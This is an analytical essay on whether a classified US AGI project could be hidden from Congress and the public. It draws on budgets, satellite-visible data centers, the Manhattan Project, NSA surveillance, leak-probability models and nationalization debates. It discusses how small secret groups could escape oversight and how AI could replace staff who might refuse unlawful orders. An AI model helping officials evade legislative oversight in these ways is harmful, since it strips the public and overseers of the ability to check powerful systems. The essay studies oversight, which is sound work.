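Ten sites like Google Omaha would cost $90 billion, almost exactly what Congress appropriated for all American intelligence in fiscal 2022. *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists $65.7 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $24.1 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations. An agency could hardly double its budget without someone asking why, so it seems the spending could not be hidden.

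Congress appropriated $101.1 billion for intelligence in fiscal 2025. The administration has requested $131.9 billion for fiscal 2027. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) lists $81.9 billion of that for the national program, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists the other $50.0 billion for the military program.

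The same money is buying more compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Omaha costs about $3 billion, but the fifth, which Epoch expects in July 2028, should hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as the first. Epoch projects 2.5 million H100-equivalents for the largest training run, which would cost about $113 billion at the site's current average cost but about $19 billion in buildings like the fifth.

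The comparison also measures the full cost of buildings that take years to finish against a single year's budget. Google spread its $9 billion over about four and a half years. Excluding electricity and staff, ten such sites built at the same pace would cost about $20 billion a year, a fifth of the 2025 intelligence budget.

An increase of that size would show up in the published totals, but outsiders might not be able to tell what it was for. The military program received $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), so the request for 2027 is $19 billion higher. The Pentagon released the new total and said it would release nothing else about the program's budget. A rise large enough to pay for two Omahas can therefore be made public without an explanation. The money could be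 for satellites, drones or anything else that supports military operations, so the rise is not evidence of an AGI project.

The project's money could also come from outside the intelligence budget. The rest of the defense budget is several times larger, and Congress once funded a very large secret program from it.

### What a visible building leaves unknown

Satellite pictures are good at establishing that a data center exists, but they reveal much less about who uses it. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site with the label "speculative", even though nobody disputes who owns it. Nor can a picture distinguish a model for designing drugs from a model for sabotaging foreign laboratories, or show whether the staff ignored a failed safety test. Abuses are found in purpose and conduct, and the record of earlier secret sites gives little reason to expect that knowing about a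 building will lead to knowledge of either.

The Army built the town of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War to house the people who enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. By 1945 it had 75,000 residents and was the fifth-largest city in the state, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*.

Reed showed in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, its peak month. That was 0.9% of the about 22,700 million that the United States generated in an average month. Many accounts wrongly put the plants' share at one-seventh. That figure comes from Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, and a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes it. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the capacity of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional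 power company, since the plants could draw about an eighth of that.

The correction matters for secrecy because a wartime economy could absorb an extra 1% of power use without attracting much attention, whereas anyone who read the national statistics might have wondered where a seventh of the country's power was going. Oak Ridge's average draw in that peak month was 269 megawatts, close to Epoch's estimate for Google Omaha.

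Members of Congress knew that the project existed. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, reported that it had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, many of whom had evidently been talking to their representatives. By February of that year, members had heard rumors of waste and were growing restless because they could find out nothing official about the project. The Senate committee on war spending, led by Harry Truman, had decided to visit the plutonium production site in Washington State, but the War Department had refused to allow it.

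Officials hid the Manhattan Project's funding under bland budget headings. At first they drew on money that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1944 they asked for $800 million for the bomb, and congressional leaders put it into a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for, according to the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Edmondson searched the floor debates and found no real discussion of the item. The interviewer puts the sum at roughly $12 billion in today's money, which is more than Epoch's estimate for Google Omaha. When other legislators asked, the leaders told them that such items were part of the war effort and beyond questioning, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

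Albert Engel, a Republican legislator from Michigan on the subcommittee for military spending, often visited military sites to look for waste. He became suspicious when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge, and he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues, told them that he did not know the nature of the project, and vouched for the scientists and contractors involved. He then advised the secretary to show Engel a rough breakdown of costs for the parts of the project that could be seen from outside, such as land, housing, roads and industrial buildings. He thought this would satisfy Engel for the time being.

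Engel and a few others eventually got their tour. According to the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, it impressed them so much that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value and found no record of what Engel thought.

Wartime conditions explain part of this. The government censored the press, and $1.2 billion was about half of 1% of federal spending over the life of the project. But ten Omahas over four and a half years would be an even smaller share of federal spending today, around 0.3%. The bigger change is that Congress now has committees with a legal right to ask, though the rules on waived special access programs can limit that right to a dozen or so people.

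In the early 1990s the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, built a headquarters of about a million square feet near Dulles airport, outside Washington. Commuters could see it from the highway, but local people thought it was an office complex of the defense contractor Rockwell International. The agency spread the costs through its budget instead of listing the headquarters as a separate item. In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee complained publicly that the agency had never properly told them the cost, which was more than $300 million. President Bill Clinton declassified the project that month. A review by the Pentagon and the CIA found no intention to mislead Congress but faulted how the agency had presented the figures.

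The senators sat on the committee that oversaw the agency and had voted for its budgets, but the building had been visible for years before they understood what it cost. Worse news, unrelated to the building, came in 1995, when reporters learned that the agency had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds. The following year the heads of the CIA and the Pentagon removed the agency's director and his deputy.

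**The NSA in Utah.** The government was far more open about the data center that the NSA built at Bluffdale, Utah. Officials held a public groundbreaking in January 2011. Anyone could learn that the NSA would use the site, that it would cost well over $1 billion and that it would have 65 megawatts of power, about a quarter of the IT power at Google Omaha. The agency said the site would support national cybersecurity. Outsiders studied the plans and published vastly different estimates of how much data it might hold. In 2014 a state records panel made the city give the site's water records to The Salt Lake Tribune.

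None of that revealed what the NSA was collecting. The agency had been collecting phone records in bulk for more than nine years by the time of the ceremony, and even a complete record of the building's power and water use would not have exposed this.

A large AGI site run by the Department of Energy would probably resemble the Utah case. The government would acknowledge the building, name the department that runs it, and perhaps make a general statement about scientific discovery. Observers could estimate the number of chips to within about a factor of two. To learn what the chips were doing, overseers would depend on the project's staff almost as much as they depended on Hayden. Still, a committee that knows about a building can demand to be briefed on it, and if it knows the building holds 200,000 chips, it can tell when the briefing accounts for only half of them.

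The same chips can train a model and then run it, so a data center can change its purpose without changing its appearance. Its physical footprint therefore does little to weaken the lesson from intelligence agencies that a secret program's purpose can drift.

### Renting computers, and needing fewer of them

A government project could rent computing capacity instead of building its own data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies own most of the world's AI supercomputers. These companies already rent much of their capacity to one another. Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for any given data center are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of the site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use. A data center would look the same from outside if an agency became one of its tenants.

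Part of the NSA's surveillance relied on equipment in decades-old phone company buildings. The public learned about a room in one of them, in San Francisco, only because Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward in 2006.

Renting could hide a modest project well, but it would work badly for a huge one. A project that needed 2.5 million H100-equivalents would take up about half of the eventual 5 million at Microsoft's Fairwater, one of the largest sites that Epoch tracks. Customers who lost capacity on that scale would complain, and investors would want to know where the revenue came from. The commission that advises Congress on China proposed giving the program's orders priority over everyone else's, which would affect other customers even more.

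How large the project must be depends on when it starts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

If the compute needed to train a model fell just as fast, a result that took 2.5 million H100-equivalents one year would take about 190,000 the next, roughly the capacity of Google's Omaha site, and 15,000 the year after. But Epoch's figure is for the cost of getting answers from a finished model, and training costs may fall more slowly. The figure also describes the price of a fixed level of ability, while the best models keep improving and the largest sites keep growing.

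The falling cost therefore does little to help a government hide a project that aims to be first, but it helps more with a second project or a secret branch of an acknowledged one. Once a company or an open program had shown how to build AGI, an agency could repeat the work with a small fraction of the equipment, at a site that would be one of hundreds its size. Running the model for a small group of officials could take even less. Looking for large buildings therefore works best before AGI exists, and an overseer who relied on it would become less able to track the technology just as it became most useful to misuse.

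### Who is watching

Foreign intelligence services are the best equipped to detect American data centers. They have their own satellites, hackers and spies, and a strong interest in what the United States is building. Distance is little protection, since Epoch AI, with commercial pictures and no secret sources, has estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese government can presumably learn at least as much about American data centers.

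*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence that assumes rivals can find a country's AI project and judge how close it is to success. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

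A large site looks easy enough to find. Judging the project's progress is harder, because a data center looks the same from orbit whether the model inside is mediocre or a month from superintelligence. Rivals would have to learn that from spies and stolen files, and the paper predicts that espionage would come before sabotage. A rival whose spies failed would have only satellite images of a very large government site, and would have good reason to assume the worst.

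Unlike those rivals, Congress has no satellites or spies. The agencies that collect and interpret satellite pictures belong to the executive branch, as an AGI project would, and they point their cameras abroad. Legislators could buy commercial pictures or read Epoch's database, but the American companies that sell such pictures operate under federal licenses that allow the government to restrict them. The government can also buy exclusive rights, as the Pentagon's mapping agency did in October 2001 for one company's pictures of Afghanistan during the bombing. European satellites make a complete blackout unlikely, and Epoch already uses them.

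The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a rival learning more about a secret project than the legislature did. Soviet intelligence was learning how the weapon worked while Engel was still asking to see the housing costs. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) recounts that in 1944 the project's historians wrongly believed it had stopped foreign spies from getting anything substantial.

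If an AGI project had a large site of its own, keeping its existence secret would do little to hide it from Beijing, but would do a good deal to exclude most of Congress. The usual justification for such secrecy is that disclosure would help an adversary, which is hard to argue about a building the adversary can photograph. The argument is stronger for the model's weights and test results, which can't be photographed by satellite.

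## What private AI companies change

Satellite photographs cannot show what an AI model can do, but anyone can try the models that companies sell and compare a classified project against them. Intelligence agencies seldom faced such a comparison because most of what they built, such as wiretaps on foreign embassies, had no civilian market. More than a billion people use AI, and the companies that sell it to them employ the researchers and own most of the chips that a government project would need.

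Private AI companies could help overseers of a classified project. Commercial models give overseers something to compare a secret model with, and the money to be made from a new model is a reason to release it. A project that depends on companies for staff, chips and revenue may also have to deal with courts, investors and customers, none of whom answer to its director. But these benefits depend on the companies staying separate from the project, and Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge into it.

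### Public models as a yardstick

Suppose an official tells the Senate intelligence committee in a closed briefing that a secret model can't yet find serious flaws in foreign software without human help. If commercial products have been finding such flaws on their own for a year, the senators have good reason to doubt the official. Staff without clearances could make the comparison using an ordinary subscription. Legislators had no similar way to check Hayden's briefings on the NSA's surveillance program.

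A government with as much compute and talent as a private AI company can probably do at least what the company can. This gives only a minimum estimate of the classified project's capabilities, and the estimate will be too high if the project is badly run and has fallen behind. It also doesn't show what officials are using the model for.

Cryptography is a good test of the idea because secret agencies and outside researchers worked on the same problems, and much of the secret history has since become public.

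### Codes that the agencies understood first

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson described another in papers of 1974 and 1976.

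GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in November 1976 without knowing about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Within two years, three other academics had published essentially the method Cocks had found. GCHQ made its work public in December 1997, but two of Ellis's papers stayed classified until 2016, The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported.

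An outsider who judged GCHQ by the open literature in 1975 would therefore have underestimated what it knew but been roughly right about what it could do. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics of public-key cryptography without understanding its significance. GCHQ served soldiers, who mostly communicate within a chain of command that can hand out keys, so it had little need to let strangers exchange messages. Its staff never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared only in the 1980s, after academics had developed the technology in public.

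Secrecy also cut the inventors off from help that an academic could have sought from the best mathematicians anywhere. According to Campbell's *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999), Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed someone who knew more number theory.

The yardstick was much less accurate for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES encrypts a message in 16 rounds under a 56-bit key, using lookup tables called S-boxes. The NSA advised on the design, and outside scientists worried that the key was too short and that the S-boxes hid a trap door for the agency. They grew more suspicious when IBM would not fully explain its design choices, saying that the NSA had asked it not to discuss the results of the agency's tests.

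Coppersmith (1994) finally gave the reason in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He had worked on the S-boxes at IBM, where his team had known since 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. In each round the cipher combines both messages with the same key bits, which cancel out when the attacker compares the results: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ marks the positions in which two bit strings differ. The attacker can then follow the difference from round to round without knowing the key.

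The S-boxes are the only obstacle to this attack, because they can turn one input difference into several output differences. If some of these are much more likely than others, an attacker with enough message pairs can find the key. IBM therefore chose S-boxes in which no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs with a given input difference produce the same output difference. An attacker would then need the target's own machine to encrypt more than a quadrillion bytes of chosen messages. IBM and the NSA kept the attack secret because it worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if they had published it.

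Outsiders began to publish the technique around 1990, about 16 years after IBM's team knew of it. In the meantime, many of them suspected that a strength the designers had kept secret was a weakness. They judged the length of the key more accurately, because anyone could assess it with arithmetic. A scientist at a government workshop in 1976 argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

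The scientists' complaints helped bring in an overseer. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, the part of the design that people were most worried about, but had not tampered with the design in any way. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that Dickie George, a technical director at the NSA, told a security conference that year that "we had to change the S-boxes" to strengthen them. Both accounts deny that there was a trap door, but they disagree about who changed the S-boxes. George had spent a year piecing the history together and found that notes from the agency's own teams did not always match.

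The agencies were so far ahead of outsiders because they had most of the experts. George said that in 1972 the NSA basically had a monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise, and that DES helped end it by giving outsiders a problem to work on. In AI, the companies have most of the experts. A secret project that left the companies alone would probably start out behind them, so commercial models should be a better guide to its abilities than published cryptography was to the NSA's in 1975. If the project took over the companies' labs, it would have the kind of monopoly that made published cryptography such a poor guide.

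### A company checks the NSA's work

In 2000 the US government adopted a standard for digital signatures based on elliptic curves, a kind of equation. The curves were generated from numbers called seeds, which the NSA supplied "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people feared that the agency had picked seeds that produced curves it could break. They had grounds for suspicion, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026).

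The usual story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who remembered making them from a joke sentence about a pay raise. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had taken less than half an hour to find where they actually came from. Someone had generated them with an ordinary random number generator, started with the computer's clock time on various days in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026) rewrote the procedure and confirmed the finding in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

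The finding limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. Two cryptographers had described a method for planting a weakness, which required choosing from about 2⁷⁰ seeds, or a billion trillion. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda generously allows 16 candidate seeds for each, which makes about a billion, far too few for the method to work. He still can't explain why roughly half the seeds that passed the known tests never appeared in the standard, though his allowance of 16 is meant to cover this.

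If an overseer had asked Solinas, he would have given an honest but mistaken answer, and the agency had found no archives to correct it. Outside technology was more reliable than insiders' memories in this case, which weakens the dependence lesson a little. But outsiders could investigate only because the seeds were in a published standard. An AGI project would publish neither its weights nor its training records, so outsiders would have nothing comparable to examine.

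This was also not a product that anyone could buy. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee had used an internal research version of Claude.

### Why companies release models, and why they hold them back

Ellis thought that cryptography was most valuable when potential adversaries knew as little as possible about it. A company mostly earns money from a model by letting people use it. If it waits too long to release the model, it loses customers to competitors while still having to pay for chips and salaries. A tax-funded government project would face neither pressure, and its directors would have reason to think about their models as Ellis did about cryptography.

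Even so, companies keep their strongest models to themselves for months. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Green noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the model behind them was "(still) unreleased". Anthropic had earlier said that model, Claude Mythos, was too powerful for immediate public release.

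Products on sale are therefore a slightly outdated benchmark for an overseer assessing a secret project. Published results, such as the attacks on HAWK and AES, provide more recent evidence, but companies choose what to publish. The delay before release could also grow. If a model is good enough at AI research, its developer might gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling it. The commercial pressure to release would then weaken just as models became more dangerous.

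### Courts, investors and customers

Private companies have standing to go to court, unlike people who don't know they are under surveillance. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with a government demand for its users' communications and fought it before the surveillance court. The government threatened fines starting at $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013. The NSA's dependence on private companies therefore led judges to hear both sides of a legal dispute, but out of public view.

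Customers can sue too. In January 2006, weeks after The New York Times revealed the warrantless interceptions, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T for helping the NSA, and dozens of similar lawsuits followed. That summer a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Congress then gave the phone companies retroactive immunity in the July 2008 surveillance law, and the judge dismissed the suits the next year. The lawsuits failed because the companies had a powerful partner in the government, and AI companies working on a national project would too.

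Secrecy can also stop a court from deciding a contractor's claims. The Navy canceled a stealth aircraft in 1991, and its builders argued that the government had withheld technical knowledge they needed. In 2011 the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because a trial would have exposed military secrets. Secrecy can keep information from investors too, since securities law lets a department head, acting with the president's authority, excuse a company from keeping normal accounts on a national security matter.

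Customers have more influence when they are informed. After the Snowden leaks, Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centers, which the NSA had been tapping. When the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in early 2026 over what the military could do with Anthropic's models, the public could follow the dispute as it happened, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's warning that he might invoke the Defense Production Act. A government laboratory that objected to its orders would be unlikely to do so publicly.

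### Whether to centralize or nationalize

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines what would change if Western AGI development were reduced to one project. Their strongest reason against it is that it would concentrate power. The important part for overseers is that rival developers have the expertise to recognize malpractice and an incentive to expose it. With one project, there would be fewer such people outside it, and no competitor would push it to sell its best systems.

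They are less sure about the usual arguments for centralizing. One project would probably be harder to steal from, but China would try harder to steal from it and might speed up its own work. They conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad" but are very uncertain, and they would change their minds if it turned out that only a single project could be made secure. Security is a serious objection to using companies as a yardstick, because once China has stolen an American company's model, an American secret project has less reason to wait.

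Most military technology comes from an open industrial base, with secrecy confined to the last few steps. This counts against the reply Aschenbrenner would make, that the choice is moot because government will step in anyway. Hadshar and Davidson add that rising training costs suggest there will be fewer projects, but not necessarily only one, since a market with revenues more than double its costs has room for a second developer.

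Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agree that a huge national program is needed, but want it to be public and civilian, like Apollo. Craig Martell used to be the Pentagon's chief AI officer. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today. Their best argument is that AGI will be useful in many fields, so a country gains most by spreading it through the economy, which a secret military program would do badly.

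They also warn that secrecy destroys trust, and cite the public's fear of nuclear power even though it has killed few Americans. That example is less convincing, because high construction costs and accidents at civilian plants also held nuclear power back. A public program like Apollo doesn't guarantee openness either, since the National Reconnaissance Office was secretly launching spy satellites while NASA televised its moon missions. An open AGI program could also have a secret counterpart, although outsiders could at least use the open program to estimate the secret one's capabilities.

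In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes even partial government ownership. He argues that markets are a process of discovery, in which many firms try things and customers decide what works, and that officials would replace this with politics. GCHQ's experience with public-key cryptography supports him, because only outsiders with different needs saw what it was for. His argument is stronger for finding uses for the largest models than for training them, which only a handful of companies can afford.

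Thierer was responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in them. By July Michael Bloomberg had warned that Trump's plan would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had mused in the spring that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

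In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covered the Snowden leaks, argues that the government should take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. His strongest argument, about sovereignty, is that a few executives control something he considers a weapon of mass destruction, while the public can't see inside their laboratories. He is right that the public sees little. But nationalizing the labs would help only if the government let people look, and it has declined to publish even its framework for testing commercial models.

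Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but Congress let its power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills within two months of the seizure. Owners facing confiscation would sue, which would make a forced takeover hard to hide. The voluntary merger that Aschenbrenner expects might never go to court.

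Public ownership does not require secrecy. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for public models built through scientific cooperation and meant to be useful to society. The government could also own half of a company and let it keep selling its products. Oversight depends less on who owns the labs than on whether outsiders can still use and study models close to the project's best.

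### What the public would lose

GCHQ's secrecy delayed public knowledge of public-key cryptography by only about six years, because Diffie and Hellman were free to invent it again. The secrecy had kept the method even from other people doing secret work. Campbell reports that one of the leading American designers of systems for verifying arms treaties first heard of digital signatures from Scientific American, and started work at once. By 1986 the method was in use in monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site. If GCHQ and the NSA had employed every capable mathematician, none of this might have happened until 1997.

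The secrecy around DES did harm that was harder to see. NTT, the Japanese telephone company, designed a cipher called FEAL without knowing about differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and the NSA had known about for more than a decade. Researchers later used the technique to break versions of FEAL. The secrecy around the elliptic curves protected nothing of value, and Valsorda thinks the resulting speculation reduced confidence in sound cryptography.

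Much more would be at stake with AGI, because a system that can do nearly all cognitive work could speed up research on most diseases, and each year that only the government had it would be a year of that research lost. Nobody can credibly estimate the size of this loss. It would be small if commercial development continued alongside a secret project, since the loss would come mostly from the researchers and chips the project took away, but very large if the project absorbed the companies and shut the public out.

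Some secrecy, however, does little to limit the public's use of a technology. The government published the whole DES algorithm and withheld only the reasoning behind it, so banks got a strong cipher while the NSA kept its advantage. Similarly, AI companies sell access to a model but keep its weights and training methods secret, and a national project could do the same. Hiding what the model can do would limit its use far more, since people can't use abilities they don't know about.

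Forethought suggests limiting a single project to training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. It suggests requiring a leading company to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for gains from better methods) of its best one. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap represents less than a year and a half of progress. If Congress applied that rule to a national project, the public would get most of the benefits a little late, and overseers would still have fairly recent models to compare with the project's. The rule would be difficult to enforce, because a company sells its models to stay in business, while a government project would share them only as long as officials kept to the policy.

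## How many people would know, and who could refuse or report

Commercial models can give overseers a rough idea of what a secret model could do, but it usually takes someone inside the project to reveal how officials are using the model. The public learned about the NSA's surveillance from a Justice Department lawyer, a retired phone company technician and a contractor who copied files. Secret programs have usually employed thousands of people, so abuses came out even though hardly any employees talked. Other officials refused to go along. In 2004, the deputy attorney general and the head of the FBI prepared to resign over the surveillance program, and President Bush changed it. An AGI project might need far fewer people, and AI might do the work of the people most likely to object.

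### How long a secret lasts

The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to know whether a hoax as large as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), he put the chance that a secret has come out after t years at

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where N is the number of people who know, and p is the chance that any one of them reveals the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that all N people keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of them doesn't. Grimes treats that as the yearly rate of exposure, much as a physicist would treat radioactive decay.

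Grimes estimated p from three scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the NSA program for collecting people's internet communications, after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for 25 years after penicillin could have cured them. The FBI's forensic laboratory ignored a chemist's warnings about bad science for six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p. He got about 4 in a million for PRISM, with 30,000 people, and for Tuskegee, with 6,700. For the FBI laboratory, with 500 people, he got 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure, 4.09 in a million, because it was the most favorable to the conspirators.

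The formula gives these chances of exposure within three years:

| People who know | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| 5,000 | 5.9% | 88% |
| 125,000 | 70% | 95% |

The individual percentages are not very reliable. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM were the NSA's entire staff, most of whom had probably never heard of the program. If only 1,000 had known, p would be 30 times higher. The formula also gives odd results for large groups, because it caps the rate of exposure at one a year. Even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, the formula would give it a 5% chance of lasting three years. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the versions of the model in which N changes over time but did not change this one.

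A more serious problem is that all three secrets came out. Secrets that were successfully kept are missing from the data, which pushes p up. GCHQ's staff kept public-key cryptography quiet for 27 years, until the agency decided to publish, and that secret could have entered Grimes's sample only if someone had leaked it. Grimes concedes that his estimate may be biased but thinks his inflated headcounts more than make up for it. They might, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets are still being kept.

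Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but in his own cases it wasn't. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal broke, and the doctors at Tuskegee had been publishing their results in medical journals for decades. Both cases lacked someone outside who understood the information and had the power to act on it.

Even if the estimate of p is badly wrong, the risk of a leak for small groups is almost proportional to the number of people who know, so a project that cuts that number from 5,000 to 50 cuts that risk roughly a hundredfold.

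### The Manhattan Project's staff and spies

The last row of the table is about the size of the Manhattan Project at its peak. The table gives a secret shared by that many people a 70% chance of coming out, yet the project ran for three years before the government announced it in August 1945. That is less surprising given that only a small fraction of the workers knew they were building an atomic bomb. The Army told people only what they needed for their jobs. The women who ran the uranium separation machines at Oak Ridge, for example, learned to keep needles within a range on a dial without learning what the machines were for. An AGI project could divide up its work in the same way, so overseers could learn little from its headcount about how many potential witnesses it had.

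The people who did understand included several Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, separately passed on information. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, which telling Congress would not have prevented.

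Grimes's model has only one kind of exposure, but a secret can reach a foreign government without reaching anyone at home. A foreign spy agency looks for unhappy insiders, protects them and publishes nothing. In 1944 a worried physicist had no comparable way to reach Congress, where only a few leaders knew of the bomb and none had staff who could understand the science.

The scientists who objected openly had little effect. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, and kept the secret. In July 1945 about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. They sent the petition through official channels, and it never reached him.

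### A secret kept by a few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argued in April 2025 that a company could keep AGI secret for some months by default. It would use the AI internally first and, for security, limit knowledge of its newest systems to its leaders, security staff and a few separate teams. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company executives and selected executive-branch officials would read their reports and decide what to do.

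He thinks this group would be prone to error. Its members would want to believe they had not been taking huge risks, and each outside expert they consulted would be another potential leak. If someone did talk, the White House could help discredit that person.

The usual argument for such secrecy is that publicity would make rivals go faster. Kokotajlo once accepted this, but he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows. He points out that the Soviet government learned of the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from Congress.

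Kokotajlo was describing a company with friends in the White House. A classified national project could have the same structure and also threaten leakers with prison. If 50 people knew, the chance of exposure within six months would be about 0.01% by Grimes's formula, or 0.6% with the higher estimate of p. Even if both figures are far too low, an overseer who counted on a leak would probably not get one while the secret mattered most.

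One objection is that AI progress has become predictable enough for outsiders to guess what a leading lab has, and that investors and other researchers hear things. Rumors probably do spread this way, but officials can dismiss them as hype, and a committee can't do much with them. The second objection comes from Kokotajlo, who says he would be wrong if the last steps to AGI required something hard to conceal, such as learning from millions of customers. A secret government project would probably avoid such a method if it could.

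The other objection is that the openness Kokotajlo wants could show competitors which research directions work. His measures include giving at least ten thousand outside researchers access to models still in internal use. This objection is a better argument for protecting training methods than for hiding what a model can do.

### When AI does the work of people who could refuse

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to have the lawmakers dragged out. The commander did not carry out the order. A colonel in the capital's defense command testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The lawmakers voted against martial law within about three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Forethought's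 *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that the officers' refusals probably prevented something much worse.

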